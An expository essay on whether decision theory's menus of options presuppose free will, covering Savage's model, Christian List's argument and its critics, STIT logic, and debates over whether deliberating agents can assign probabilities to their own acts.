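# Modelling bounded agents without taking a position on free will

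## The question and the terms it needs

Decision theory studies how agents choose, or ought to choose, among the acts open to them, given what they believe and value. Economists use it to model consumers and firms, philosophers use it to work out what makes a set of preferences rational, and computer scientists use it to design programs that act in the world. In this literature, an agent is anything that can deliberate and act. It is usually a person, but biologists sometimes describe animals as agents, and engineers describe software that way. Each model starts from a list of things the agent could do.

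The list seems hard to reconcile with the idea that an agent's beliefs and desires completely determine what she chooses on any occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) reports this as the standard view in the field, though a disputed one. A deterministic computer program is a plainer case, because it does the same thing every time it runs from the same starting state on the same input. If only one act was ever going to happen, it is unclear in what sense the agent had several available. Decision theory may therefore assume that agents have free will, it may conflict with free will, or its models may work equally well whether or not agents have it.

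### Decision problems, menus and choice functions

The best-known formal model of a decision comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who published it in 1954. It keeps apart what the agent wants and what the agent is unsure of. *Outcomes* are the good or bad things that can happen to the agent. *States* are features of the world that the agent does not control and may not know. An *act* is then a function that pairs each state with an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with someone about to take a walk:

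| | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella at home | dry, with nothing to carry | soaked |
| Take the umbrella | dry, with an umbrella to carry | dry, with an umbrella to carry |

Two sets of numbers complete the problem. A *utility* u measures how much the agent wants an outcome, and a *probability* P measures the agent's confidence in a state. The *expected utility* of an act f is the average of the utilities it might yield, with each weighted by the probability of the state that would yield it:

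U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)), summed over all states s.

Suppose staying dry with nothing to carry has utility 10, staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 7, and getting soaked has utility 0. The walker thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of rain. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Taking it has an expected utility of 7 whatever the weather, so according to the theory, the walker should take the umbrella. If the probability of rain were below 30 per cent, the walker should leave it at home.

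An agent doesn't have to calculate expected utilities for the theory to apply to her. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts obey certain axioms (for instance, that she can rank any two acts, and that her rankings never run in a circle), there are a probability function and a utility function on which she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility, so she behaves as if she were maximising it. Encyclopedia.com's article *Decision Theory* treats the expected utility formula as a standard for assessing the results of a decision procedure, which leaves open what the procedure is.

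Savage's proof requires the agent to have preferences over every possible pairing of states with outcomes, including the "act" of getting soaked on the walk whether or not it rains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no agent could perform that act, even in principle. A ranking of acts therefore does not settle which acts are available to an agent, and the modeller has to specify those separately.

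An *option* is an act that a model lists as available to the agent in a given situation, and a *menu* is the set of options in that situation. A *choice function* is a rule C that assigns to each menu the option the agent takes from it, or several options if they tie. In *Decision theory presupposes free will* (2024), the philosopher Christian List imagines someone who takes the apple from {apple, banana, coconut}, the banana from {banana, coconut} and the apple from {apple, banana}. Three fruits make seven non-empty menus, so the full function has seven entries, three of them trivial because the menu holds a single fruit. A preference for apple over banana and banana over coconut reproduces every choice in the example.

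Economists like choice functions because they can observe them by offering a person a menu and recording what she takes. The definition requires only that the function C pick something from each menu, so a short program with a lookup table satisfies it as well as a person does.

### Determinism and free will

*Determinism* is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, logically entails every later state. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, the state of the world in 1900 and the laws together entail that a man named Ted will walk to his fridge for a beer when the football starts.

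People often confuse determinism with predictability and with fatalism. A finite reasoner inside a deterministic world may be unable to work out what comes next, and a world with some chance in it may still contain very predictable parts. Determinism can look like a claim about forecasting because the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future. Fatalism is the idea that certain events will happen whatever anyone does. Determinism does not imply this, since Ted gets his beer because he goes and fetches it. Whether determinism is true of the actual world remains unsettled, and some philosophers doubt that anyone could find out.

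*Free will* is harder to define without taking sides. Most accounts treat it as the kind of control over one's actions that makes praise and blame fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) identifies two common conditions: the agent could have done otherwise, and she is the source of what she does. Philosophers divide into three broad camps over how free will fits with determinism.

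Libertarians (the name has nothing to do with the political movement) hold that people have free will and that free will is incompatible with determinism, so determinism is false. In their view, the past and the laws of nature leave more than one possible future open to a free agent.

Compatibilists hold that people can have free will even if determinism is true. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume defended the classical version, on which a person was able to do otherwise if she would have done otherwise had she chosen to. Determinism does not make that conditional false.

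Sceptics hold that nobody has free will. Some, like Spinoza, think that everything happens by necessity. Others add that chance would not give us free will either, because an agent has no more control over a random act than over one determined by the past.

Much of the dispute over free will is about what "could have done otherwise" means, and both obvious readings have problems. On the classical compatibilist test, a person could have done otherwise if they would have done so had they chosen to. Suppose Luke's agoraphobia makes him unable even to choose to go outside. He would still go if he chose to, so he passes the test for an ability he seems to lack. Libertarians propose a stricter test, on which a different act must have been possible with everything up to the moment of choice held fixed, including the agent's psychology. This gives the right answer about Luke, but in a deterministic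 world it also implies that a healthy man who doesn't raise his hand was unable to raise it. Compatibilists think this is too strict, but they then have to explain how the healthy man differs from Luke. Anyone who claims that a decision-maker's options are "really possible" faces the same problem, because the claim means different things on the two tests.

### What a menu might assume

Suppose a modeller writes down the menu {apple, banana} for a shopper. The modeller might be assuming that the shopper really can take either fruit. Philosophers call this *alternative possibilities*: the agent really could take more than one course of action. The modeller might be assuming only that the shopper believes she can take either, whether or not the belief is true. Or the modeller might be listing two acts to compare them, without assuming anything about what is possible or what the shopper believes.

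In ordinary cases, one of these assumptions can hold without the others. A shopper who has not noticed the bananas can take one, but does not believe that he can. A traveller deciding whether to catch the 9:15, unaware that the company has cancelled it, believes that she can catch it when she cannot. A chess program lists thirty legal moves and scores each of them. Its programmer can describe this without saying that the program has beliefs about what it can do, and without asking whether a deterministic machine could have made a different move.

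The dispute is over which of these assumptions a model of choice needs. List argues that it needs real alternative possibilities. The economist Itzhak Gilboa, whom List quotes, calls free will an illusion but thinks the illusion is "essential to rational decision making", so for him what matters is what the agent believes. Many economists give their models an "as if" reading, in which people behave as though they were picking the best item from a list. On that reading, economists need not assume anything further about the list.

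The three camps on free will do not correspond exactly to these answers. A sceptic can agree with Gilboa that deliberating agents must believe they have options. A compatibilist can accept List's wording but take "possible" to mean only that the agent would take the other fruit if she chose to, although List means something stronger. We can therefore settle what a model of choice needs without first settling who is right about free will, provided the model does not turn out to need alternative possibilities in the libertarian's sense.

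### Two theories of what makes an option good

Decision theorists also disagree about how to value an option once it is on the menu. *Causal decision theory* values an act by what it would bring about. *Evidential decision theory* values an act by how good the news of its being done would be. The two usually agree, because good acts tend to be good news. They part in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in only if the forecast was that the agent would take one box:

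| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by the probability of the forecast *given* the act. If the predictor is right nine times in ten whichever way the agent chooses, the expected value of taking one box is 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and that of taking both is 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. Causal decision theorists object that the act cannot change a forecast that already exists, so the agent should use the same probability p of a one-box forecast for both acts. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports the usual complaint against this reasoning, that people who take one box end up richer, and the usual reply, that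 the set-up happens to reward irrationality.

Both theories treat both options as available even though someone has already forecast, with good accuracy, which one the agent will take. The evidential calculation uses the probability of a state given an act, which is the probability of the two together divided by the probability of the act. This ratio is undefined when the act's probability is zero, so an agent who is certain that she will not take an option cannot use the formula to value it.

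### Bounded agents and the delivery robot

A choice function maps a menu to an option and leaves out the time and work of choosing. Real agents have to do that work, and expected utility is usually too laborious to calculate directly. A *bounded agent* is an agent with limited time, memory and computing steps in which to decide. The basic difficulty, according to the textbook section *Computational Limits* in Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, is that it may be little use to spend ten minutes working out what would have been the best thing to do ten minutes ago. In the book's worked example, the agent finds better answers as it computes, but the loss from waiting grows steadily. It does best to stop after about 2.5 units of time, and past 4.3 units it would have done better to act on its first guess.

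To be complete, a model that gives its agent a deadline also needs to specify what happens if the agent hasn't decided by then. Ruby points out in *Decision theory*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, that something always gets done, even if that something is nothing. If a model leaves out what happens after a missed deadline, then for some menus it doesn't specify what the agent does.

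The *default* is what happens if the agent's deliberation produces no decision. It is often inaction, but not always. For example, a driver who is still weighing up an exit as she passes it carries on down the motorway at full speed. The default also differs from the *null action*, which is doing nothing when the model lists that as an option. An agent can compare the null action with the other options and pick it, whereas the default takes effect without the agent picking it.

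A simple machine shows all these parts together. A delivery robot comes to a junction in a corridor. Its program is deterministic, so the same sensor readings and the same memory contents always produce the same output. Its menu has three options:

| Option | Actual value | Value the program assigns before calculating |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | 6 | 6 |
| Go right | 10 | 10 or 0, with equal chances |
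| Stay | 0 | 0 |

The robot can find out that going right is worth 10 only by calculating, which takes time. The program writes its decision to an output register, a small piece of memory that the motor controller reads at a fixed deadline. If the register holds "left" or "right" at that moment, the robot turns that way. If it holds "stay" or is empty, the robot does not move.

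## Does a menu of options presuppose free will?

An engineer can write down the delivery robot's three options without considering free will. Most decision theorists do the same when they model people. List thinks they unknowingly assume that the people they describe have free will. He argues that explanations of human choice stop making sense without this assumption, and he takes the success of those explanations as evidence that people have free will.

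### List's conditions for free will

On List's definition, an agent has free will if and only if she meets three conditions:

- *Intentional agency*: she pursues goals and responds intelligibly to her surroundings.
- *Alternative possibilities*: she has more than one course of action to choose from.
- *Causal control*: her own intentions cause what she does, so her actions are not merely the product of physical processes beneath the level of intention.

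Many compatibilists would relax the second condition, so that someone who never faces a real choice could still count as free. List keeps the condition without weakening it, but he does not require a free agent to control everything that formed her preferences, which he thinks nobody could do.

His 2024 paper defends only the first two conditions and leaves causal control to his other work. Someone could therefore accept its whole argument and still doubt that intentions cause actions.

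The case for intentional agency is that social scientists have no other way to explain what people do. Nobody knows how to explain votes for populist parties by describing voters' neurons. An astronomer explains the motion of Mars with a rule that takes each state of the solar system to the next, and Mars has no options in that explanation. A social scientist usually explains an action by saying that the agent had more than one option, considered them (slowly or by instinct), and picked one that made sense given her beliefs and goals.

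The assumption behind this, which List calls the *openness of choices*, is that whenever an agent comes to a point of choice, her path so far has several continuations that are possible for her, and she will choose one of them. Decision theorists draw this as a tree. A tree with three left-or-right choices in a row has eight paths. After the agent goes left, four of them remain, and after she then goes right, two remain. An act is possible at a given point if at least one of the remaining paths contains it. Suppose that left, right, left is the rational path. List argues that the other seven must be possible too, though irrational, because otherwise a theory of rationality would have nothing to select from.

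### What happens to advice and explanation without options

People use decision theory both to give advice and to explain behaviour. List asks what would become of each use if only one act were ever possible.

Suppose a financial adviser tells a client to sell her shares. If the adviser lists only the one act that is possible for her, the advice is trivial. If he lists several acts, he may recommend one that she cannot perform, which would violate the principle that "ought" implies "can". A sceptic could reinterpret decision theory as a way to find out which of several apparent options is the only real one. List replies that nobody uses it for that, and that the reinterpretation would erase the distinction between what is rational and what is possible.

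A compatibilist will answer that the client *can* sell, because she would succeed if she tried. List (2011), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, argues that "she would succeed if she tried" doesn't mean the same as "she can". Suppose that an agent doesn't try to do something, and that she cannot do it if she doesn't try. Then she cannot do it, but it doesn't follow that she would fail if she tried. A general disposition to succeed isn't enough for ability either. A pianist who normally plays a Beethoven sonata flawlessly may freeze at an audition, and there is a clear sense in which she cannot play it then.

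These examples are good evidence about the ordinary meaning of "can", but weaker evidence about what advice requires. The financial adviser mainly needs to know that the sale will go through if the client decides on it. He also needs some chance of influencing her decision, since there is little point in advising the agoraphobic Luke to go for a walk. Both conditions could hold in a deterministic world.

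List's argument about explanation starts from the choice function over fruit. He reads each entry as describing what a person chooses from a set of possible options, such as the apple when both an apple and a banana are possible. If only the apple was ever possible, economists need another way to read the entry, and List considers several.

They could say that the person *falsely believes* she can take either fruit. But then an observer who wants to know her choice function has to find out what she believes. That would undermine the "revealed preference" approach, in which economists infer a person's preferences from her choices alone.

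If the false belief is instead the modeller's, then whenever economists mistakenly think several acts are possible, they have been explaining why only one is. Oddly, in research on people who fail to notice some of their options, the unaware person would then have a more accurate picture of her situation than the economist studying her, because her list of options is shorter.

A third proposal is that a banana is available to Alice if somebody else in her situation, such as Bob, would take it. List asks what makes it the same situation. The answer cannot be that Alice and Bob have the same options, since the proposal was meant to define which options are available. We could imagine a copy of the world in which Bob has replaced Alice and everything else is the same, but nobody can observe such a copy. It is also doubtful that the idea is coherent when Alice is deciding whether to marry Bob.

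### From a useful assumption to a true one

Even if decision theorists cannot do without free will, it might be a useful fiction, in keeping with economists' "as if" readings and with Gilboa's view of free will as a necessary illusion. List's reply depends on the last step of the following argument:

1. We can explain and predict human behaviour reasonably well.
2. We can do so only by treating people as agents who make choices.
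3. Treating them this way relies on the postulate that they have free will.
4. If our good explanations cannot do without a postulate, we have provisional reason to believe it.

List concludes that we have provisional reason to believe in free will. He defends the fourth premise by comparison with physics. Nobody has seen a Higgs boson, but physicists believe in it because a theory that includes it best explains the data from their detectors. Hardly anyone can picture what it means for mass to curve space, but scientists still believe in gravity. List accepts that an economist could consistently treat all unobservable things, including gravity, as convenient fictions. He objects to believing in gravity for its explanatory value while refusing to believe in choice.

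The comparison is less secure than it looks, because an assumption can be indispensable in practice and still be false. Naval architects could not design a hull by tracking molecules, so they treat water as a continuous fluid, even though they know from a more detailed theory that it isn't. A free-will sceptic can likewise say that options are indispensable in practice but that a deterministic physics would show them to be unreal. List therefore needs a further argument, beyond indispensability, to show that physics, even if deterministic, would not contradict what decision theorists say about options.

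### How options could survive physical determinism

The philosopher Helen Steward holds that determinism would rule out agency, because to act is to settle something that was open until then. List (2023), in *Agential possibilities*, agrees that agents need open matters to settle but denies that the openness has to be physical. A theory of human behaviour describes people in terms of beliefs, goals and surroundings, and many different arrangements of particles fit the same description. So physics might allow each arrangement only one future while the description is compatible with several.

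Take a world with four possible physical histories, each covering two moments in a fruit shop:

| History | Physical states | Agent's level, first moment | Agent's level, second moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p1, then q1 | undecided between the fruits | takes the apple |
| 2 | p2, then q2 | undecided between the fruits | takes the banana |
| 3 | p3, then q3 | set on the apple | takes the apple |
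| 4 | p4, then q4 | not hungry | takes nothing |

This world is physically deterministic, because each first state leads to exactly one second state. But p1 and p2 differ only in details that a psychologist would ignore, such as the exact position of some molecules. At the agent's level they are one state, "undecided between the fruits", which has two possible continuations. The shopper in that state can take either fruit, in the sense that each act belongs to some history that fits her agent-level past. The shopper who is set on the apple has only one continuation.

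A history h assigns a physical state h(t) to every time t. Determinism means that any two possible histories that agree up to some time are identical. A function σ maps each physical state to the agent-level state it gives rise to, so the agent-level history corresponding to h assigns σ(h(t)) to each time t. If σ maps different physical states to the same agent-level state, as here, where σ(p1) = σ(p2), then agent-level histories can agree up to a time and then diverge, even though determinism prevents physical histories from doing so. An act is *agentially possible* for someone at time t if she performs it in at least one agent-level history that agrees with her own up to t.

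The construction proves that openness at one level is consistent with determinism at another. It doesn't prove that people have such openness, because σ might be such that no agent-level history branches. List accepts this, and says that a successful deterministic theory of psychology would refute him. He thinks such a theory is unlikely, because factors such as genes, upbringing and peer groups typically account for only part of the variation in what people do.

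This dependence on psychology is somewhat awkward. If psychologists found a deterministic theory, List would have to say that no menu ever held more than one real option, yet economists could record what people take from trays of fruit exactly as before.

### Objections to the change of level

The biologist Jerry Coyne attacked the theory on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, soon after List published a book on it in 2019. In *More about Christian List's confusing views of free will* (2019), he complained that List's view is not compatibilism, because a compatibilist accepts determinism all the way from molecules to behaviour. This objection is largely about labels, and List calls his position "compatibilist libertarianism". In *Once more* (2019), Coyne takes List to mean that the underlying physical states diverge at the moment of decision, and that this "somehow" gives the agent several possible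 decisions. But in List's model the physical histories differ from the start, as p1 and p2 do in the fruit shop, and only the coarser description branches.

Coyne's suspicion still stands after the correction, and the philosopher Leonhard Menges puts it more carefully in *Free will, determinism, and the right levels of description* (2021). He imagines Afia, who is thirsty and later gets up for a glass of water. Her thirst could have had either of two physical bases, one of which would have led her to stay at her desk. Once we learn that she got up, we can work out which basis her thirst had. It then seems natural to say that there was nothing she could have done to stay at her desk. The same applies to the shopper. If she took the apple, she was in p1 all along, and taking the banana belongs to a history that starts in p2.

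Other critics reach similar conclusions. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, starts from assumptions List is committed to and builds a probabilistic model in which physical determinism rules out doing otherwise at the agent's level. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* uses an example, the "atomic slit case", to argue that physical information bears on what an agent can do.

List's best reply comes from the linguist Angelika Kratzer. In her account, "can" is always relative to some set of facts, which speakers often leave unstated. For example, we can fly to Paris given the available transport, but not given our bank balance. Kratzer imagines a judge who wonders whether a murderer could have acted otherwise. A philosopher tells him that the question is senseless because, given the whole situation, the murderer could not have. The philosopher has misunderstood the judge,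 who was not holding the whole situation fixed. List thinks that when we ask what agents can do, we hold fixed the facts that a theory of agency mentions, but not the positions of molecules.

Menges accepts that "can" has several senses but doubts that List's is the most natural one. If Afia becomes a physicist and someone asks whether she could have become a lawyer, they might well be asking whether that life was ever accessible to her, given her exact physical state. Neither side seems to win this dispute about everyday speech. Someone modelling a menu has an easier task, because she decides what to hold fixed. Economists exclude options a shopper can't afford, but include those that the state of her neurons will keep her from choosing.

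This use of context doesn't require List's levels. In *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, Knowles defends compatibilism by arguing that determinism doesn't rule out the kind of possibility that free will needs, but calls List's agent-level version of this argument questionable.

Menges's other objection is about blame. In his example, Charlie and Dadi both murder Afia to stop her winning a Nobel Prize before they do, and they have the same desires, doubts and intentions. The only difference is that Charlie's mental states, unlike Dadi's, could have had other physical bases. List's theory implies that only Charlie could have done otherwise, so only he is a candidate for blame. Menges finds it hard to believe that such a remote fact could matter morally, and his doubt seems reasonable. He recommends first working out what kind of control fair blame requires, and then asking psychologists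 whether people have it. An economist who only wants to write down a menu can ignore this objection. But if Menges is right, decision theory could presuppose agential possibilities without presupposing free will in the sense that sceptics deny.

The objection most relevant to models of choice is about luck. Suppose that everything about the shopper's psychology, including her preference for apples, leaves it open which fruit she takes. Then nothing about her explains why she took the apple, and she seems lucky to have got what she wanted. List and Rabinowicz (2011), in *Two Intuitions about Free Will*, reply that we should distinguish the acts possible for an agent from those she *endorses*. When Martin Luther said that he could do no other than stand by his criticisms of the Church, he could have recanted, but he could not have endorsed recanting. He acted freely because he had alternatives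 and endorsed the one he took.

Kokko (2023), in *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will to Answer the Challenge from Indeterminism*, asks whether Luther, with his values as they were, might really have recanted. If so, it was luck that he acted on his values. If not, his psychology as a whole was deterministic, which List says would destroy free will. Kokko thinks we should accept the second answer, because an agent deliberates so that her reasons determine what she does, and any chance of acting against them, even one in a million, makes her slightly worse at doing what she has reason to do.

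Kokko therefore separates the options from the process that chooses among them. The options are open when we describe them alone, but only one outcome is left once we add the process and the agent's reasons, as it should be. Kokko points out that List's own formal models of choice already work this way, with an open set of options and a non-random function that chooses from it. His repair deals with luck, but it changes what it means for an alternative to be possible, since the shopper can choose the banana only in a description that omits the preference for apples.

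### Menus as inputs to a fixed procedure

If the function that picks from a menu can be deterministic, we can read the fruit table in a way that List does not consider and Kokko does not propose. The assessment of this reading that follows is not theirs either.

Suppose the choice function is the input-output table of a fixed procedure that takes a menu and returns an act. The row that pairs {apple, banana} with the apple means that if someone offers the agent a tray with an apple and a banana, she takes the apple. The row for {banana, coconut} describes what she does with a different tray. Each row gives the one act she takes from that row's tray, so the table doesn't depend on whether she might have taken the banana from the first tray. Similarly, a multiplication table lists 3 × 4 as 12 and 3 × 5 as 15 without requiring that 3 × 4 might have been 15.

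This reading avoids List's objections to the other three. An experimenter can observe what is on the tray, so she can fill in the table without asking what the person believes. Nobody has to hold a false belief about what is possible, because a menu no longer lists what the person could do with everything about her held fixed. Alice and Bob are in the same situation when they face the same tray under the same rules, and they take different fruit because they follow different procedures.

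The input-output reading can also keep preferences, as rankings that reproduce her choices across all the menus, though there may be no such ranking. If she took the apple from the full tray of apple, banana and coconut but the banana from {apple, banana}, no single strict ranking would fit both choices. List points out that an option nobody chooses can still affect what people do, and he thinks this is hard to understand unless they could have chosen it. In this example, the coconut changes her choice even though she never takes it. The input-output reading accounts for this by treating the coconut as part of the input.

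List could fairly ask what puts the banana on the menu and keeps the shop's cash register off it. A workable answer is that each listed act would happen if the procedure selected it. The banana can be taken from the tray, and an engineer can write "left" into the robot's output register and watch it turn left. This answer brings back the conditional that List rejects as an account of free will, and it has a drawback here too. "Go outside" is on Luke's menu because he would get outside if he decided to, but his choice function never picks it. The table doesn't distinguish between his being unwilling and his being unable. Anyone who needs that distinction, as a doctor would, has to add a theory of what Luke is capable of deciding.

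The explanation of her choice changes slightly. When we say that she took the apple because she prefers it to the banana, we now compare her with someone who has the opposite preference and would have taken the banana, rather than comparing two acts that were both open to her. The explanation still gives economists most of what they want, such as a prediction of what she will do when the shop runs out of apples.

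The reading does much worse with advice, because a table of what a procedure does contains no instructions. We can still use a utility function to judge an output, and say that a chess program missed a better move, without supposing that the same program could have found it in the same position. We can also treat advice as a further input, so that the shopper may take a banana if she is told that the bananas are riper. But this only explains how advice works when it succeeds. If the advice was never going to move her, it is unclear in what sense she *ought* to have taken the banana. Saying that the advice was for whoever designs the procedure raises the same question again, because the designer also has a menu.

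This loss will matter a great deal to some decision theorists. Spohn's *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will* describes decision theory, at least the part that interests philosophers, as a theory of how we should rationally act given our beliefs and desires, whereas free will concerns what actually determines our acts. For anyone interested in how we should act, List's argument from advice still has force, though it supports real alternative possibilities only if "ought" requires more than the compatibilist's "can". His argument from explanation is weaker, because economists can use menus to record, explain and predict choices without claiming anything about what was possible for the person at the time. Without that claim, the third premise of the argument from indispensability needs some other support.

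### A logic that builds in open futures

Other formalisms leave less room for interpretation. The philosophers Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced *STIT logic* (from "seeing to it that") in the 1980s to analyse sentences about what agents do. Its models consist of moments arranged in a tree that branches towards the future. A *history* is one complete path through the tree, and many histories can pass through the same moment. At each moment, the model divides those histories into groups for each agent, one for each choice she can make there. Her choice narrows the future to one group, but she usually cannot narrow it to a single history.

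Suppose that four histories pass through the moment at which the shopper reaches for the fruit:

| Her choice | Rain in the afternoon | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | history 1 | history 2 |
| Banana | history 3 | history 4 |

If history 1 comes about, she sees to it that she has an apple, because she has one in every history in her chosen group. She doesn't see to it that it rains, because history 2 is in the same group and is dry. In all four histories, she either has an apple or doesn't, so on this simple definition she sees to that too. The "deliberative" version of the operator excludes such trivial cases by adding the condition that an agent sees to something only if it is false in at least one history that passes through the moment.

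If only one history passes through each moment, the simple definition implies that the shopper sees to it that everything true is true, including the weather. On the deliberative definition she never sees to anything, because there is no other history in which anything true could be false. Belnap, Perloff and Ming Xu's 2001 book on the subject is subtitled *Agents and Choices in Our Indeterminist World*, and they meant the branches to represent how the world is. A physical determinist could still use the logic by drawing the tree at List's agent level, where p1 and p2 count as one moment. But the deliberative operator would still need branches to be useful, whereas the fruit table has none.

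## What an agent must believe about its own choice while deciding

The shopper in the fruit shop knows that she prefers apples and that she takes what she prefers, so she can infer that she will not take the banana. But to tell that the apple is the better choice, she has to compare it with the banana, and so has to think of taking the banana as something she might do. Gilboa's puzzle is that a rational agent must consider acts that she knows herself well enough to rule out. On his view she needs an illusion of free will, in which both fruits are open to her although one of them isn't.

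Game theorists face the same difficulty when they assume that all the players know one another to be rational. Wlodek Rabinowicz points out in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) that a player who knows he is rational, and can work out which moves are rational, also knows that he will not make any of the others. One remedy is to assume only that each player believes the *other* players are rational, since he can usually decide on a single move without considering whether he is rational himself. Some philosophers apply a similar remedy to all decisions, and deny that agents have any opinion, while deciding, about what they will do.

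### No probabilities for one's own acts

An *act credence* is the probability an agent assigns to taking an option while she is deciding whether to take it. Spohn holds that a model of her decision should contain no act credences. Levi (2007) defends much the same thesis in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Many philosophers accept the weaker claim that a deliberating agent cannot be certain which option she will take. Spohn and Levi also rule out intermediate probabilities, such as her thinking it 70 per cent likely that she will take the apple.

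The ban applies only to the decision she is making now. She can still think it 70 per cent likely that she will buy apples next Tuesday, because she can predict that later decision.

Spohn's main reason is that the walker can decide about the umbrella without the probability that she will take it. She needs only the probability of rain and the utilities of getting wet and of carrying an umbrella. Once she has found the better option, she can easily predict that she will choose it, but this prediction follows from the decision and adds nothing to it.

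Spohn derives another principle from the principle of no probabilities for acts. It says that acts are *exogenous*, meaning that they have no causes inside the decision model. He relies on the theory of causal Bayes nets, in which a modeller draws an arrow from each cause to its effect and records how probable the effect is given each state of its causes. Spohn only outlines the derivation, but an example shows how it can work. Suppose the shopper's model has an arrow from low blood sugar to taking the banana. She gives low blood sugar a probability of 0.5, and the probability that she takes the banana is 0.8 if her blood sugar is low and 0.2 if it isn't. Her overall probability of taking the banana is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, which is an act credence. If the model may not contain one, the modeller has to remove that arrow and any other that leads into the act.

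Spohn accepts that an act can have causes, and that these may even determine it. A psychologist's diagram of the shopper will include arrows from her beliefs and desires to what she does. The shopper's own diagram is the same but without the arrows into her act, so her act has no causes in her own model.

Spohn admits that this looks like too easy a way to reconcile freedom with determinism, because the observer seems to have the whole picture and the agent only an incomplete copy. He replies that the observer cannot complete his picture without the agent's. Psychologists explain behaviour partly by comparing it with what would have been rational, and they can only find out what is rational by reasoning about how one ought to act. Spohn concludes that it is true, from the agent's perspective, that our acts are first causes.

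His two principles don't support a conclusion that strong. The shopper leaves the causes of her act out of her diagram because she doesn't need them to compare fruit. She can leave them out and still believe they exist, just as someone can draw a road map without footpaths and still believe the countryside has them. The principles describe how to build a model, and a determinist can follow them.

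The ban on act credences also spreads to other events. Let A be an act and E an event whose probability differs depending on whether the agent does A. Rabinowicz notes that the probability calculus then implies:

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E given not-A)] ÷ [P(E given A) − P(E given not-A)]

In a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor is right nine times in ten, an agent who thinks it 70 per cent likely that the forecast was "one box" is committed to a probability of (0.7 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75 that she will take one box. If she may not assign a probability to her own choice while deciding, she may not assign one to the forecast either. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), finds such consequences hard to believe. In his example, he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife will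 worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Under the same restriction, he may not have any view of how likely she is to worry until he has decided.

### Bets on what one is about to do

Spohn and Levi also have an argument from betting. Many decision theorists measure how strongly someone believes something by the highest price she would pay for a bet on it. If she would pay up to 3 for a ticket that pays 5 if it rains, she is 60 per cent confident of rain. This method fails when the bet is on her own acts.

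Suppose act A is worth 10 to the agent and act B is worth 8. Someone offers her a ticket that costs 1 and pays 5 if she does B:

| | Do A | Do B |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket | 10 − 1 = 9 | 8 + 5 − 1 = 12 |
| Refuse the ticket | 10 | 8 |

Her best plan is to buy the ticket and do B. She would do this at any price below 3, since at a price of 3 she would end up with 8 + 5 − 3 = 10, the same as she gets by refusing the ticket and doing A. If that limit measured her belief, she would be 60 per cent confident that she will do B. But she would pay up to 48 for a ticket that pays 50, which would make her 96 per cent confident of the same act, and she would pay nothing for a ticket that pays 2. Her limit is always 2 less than the prize because A is worth 2 more than B, so it doesn't measure any belief.

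Levi considers an agent who can buy a ticket that pays 5 if she does A, which is better than her alternative, B. She loses nothing by paying 5 for the ticket and then doing A. If the price she would pay measures her credence, she is therefore certain that she will do A. Levi holds that an act is an option for an agent only if it is a serious possibility for her, meaning that it is compatible with everything she fully believes. B would then not be an option. The same reasoning would remove every irrational act from every set of options, leaving a theory of rational choice with nothing to rule out. To avoid this, Levi bans act credences, which are the agent's credences about what she will choose. He argues that an agent cannot use such a credence to calculate expected values, which in his view makes it useless for deliberation, but he doesn't say that having one is contradictory.

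### What the bets fail to show

Rabinowicz accepts that no betting rate measures an act credence, but denies that this shows the credence doesn't exist. In the example, the offer of the ticket gives the agent a new reason to do B, so it changes how likely she is to do B. Similarly, a hot thermometer misreads the temperature of a drop of water because it warms the drop, but the drop had a temperature before anyone measured it. Hájek gives a case without deliberation. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying and his confidence would drop.

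Rabinowicz even describes a bet that wouldn't affect the agent's motives. The agent agrees to trade a ticket that pays out if she does B. The price is fixed, but the other party will decide whether she has to buy or sell, and she has no idea which. Suppose the ticket pays 10 and she thinks it 30 per cent likely that she will do B. At a price of 4 she would lose 1 on average by buying, and at a price of 2 she would lose 1 on average by selling. If she wants to guard against the worse case, she will agree only at a price of 3, which matches her credence. Since she doesn't know whether she will buy or sell, the bet gives her no motive to do B or to avoid it. Rabinowicz concedes that people are hardly ever so completely uncertain, so the example proves that act credences could show up in betting but doesn't provide a practical way to measure them.

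He also thinks act credences can be useful. An agent who is very unlikely to choose some option, and doesn't find it attractive at first sight, can save time by not thinking about it much. This matters for bounded agents, who cannot examine every option with equal care.

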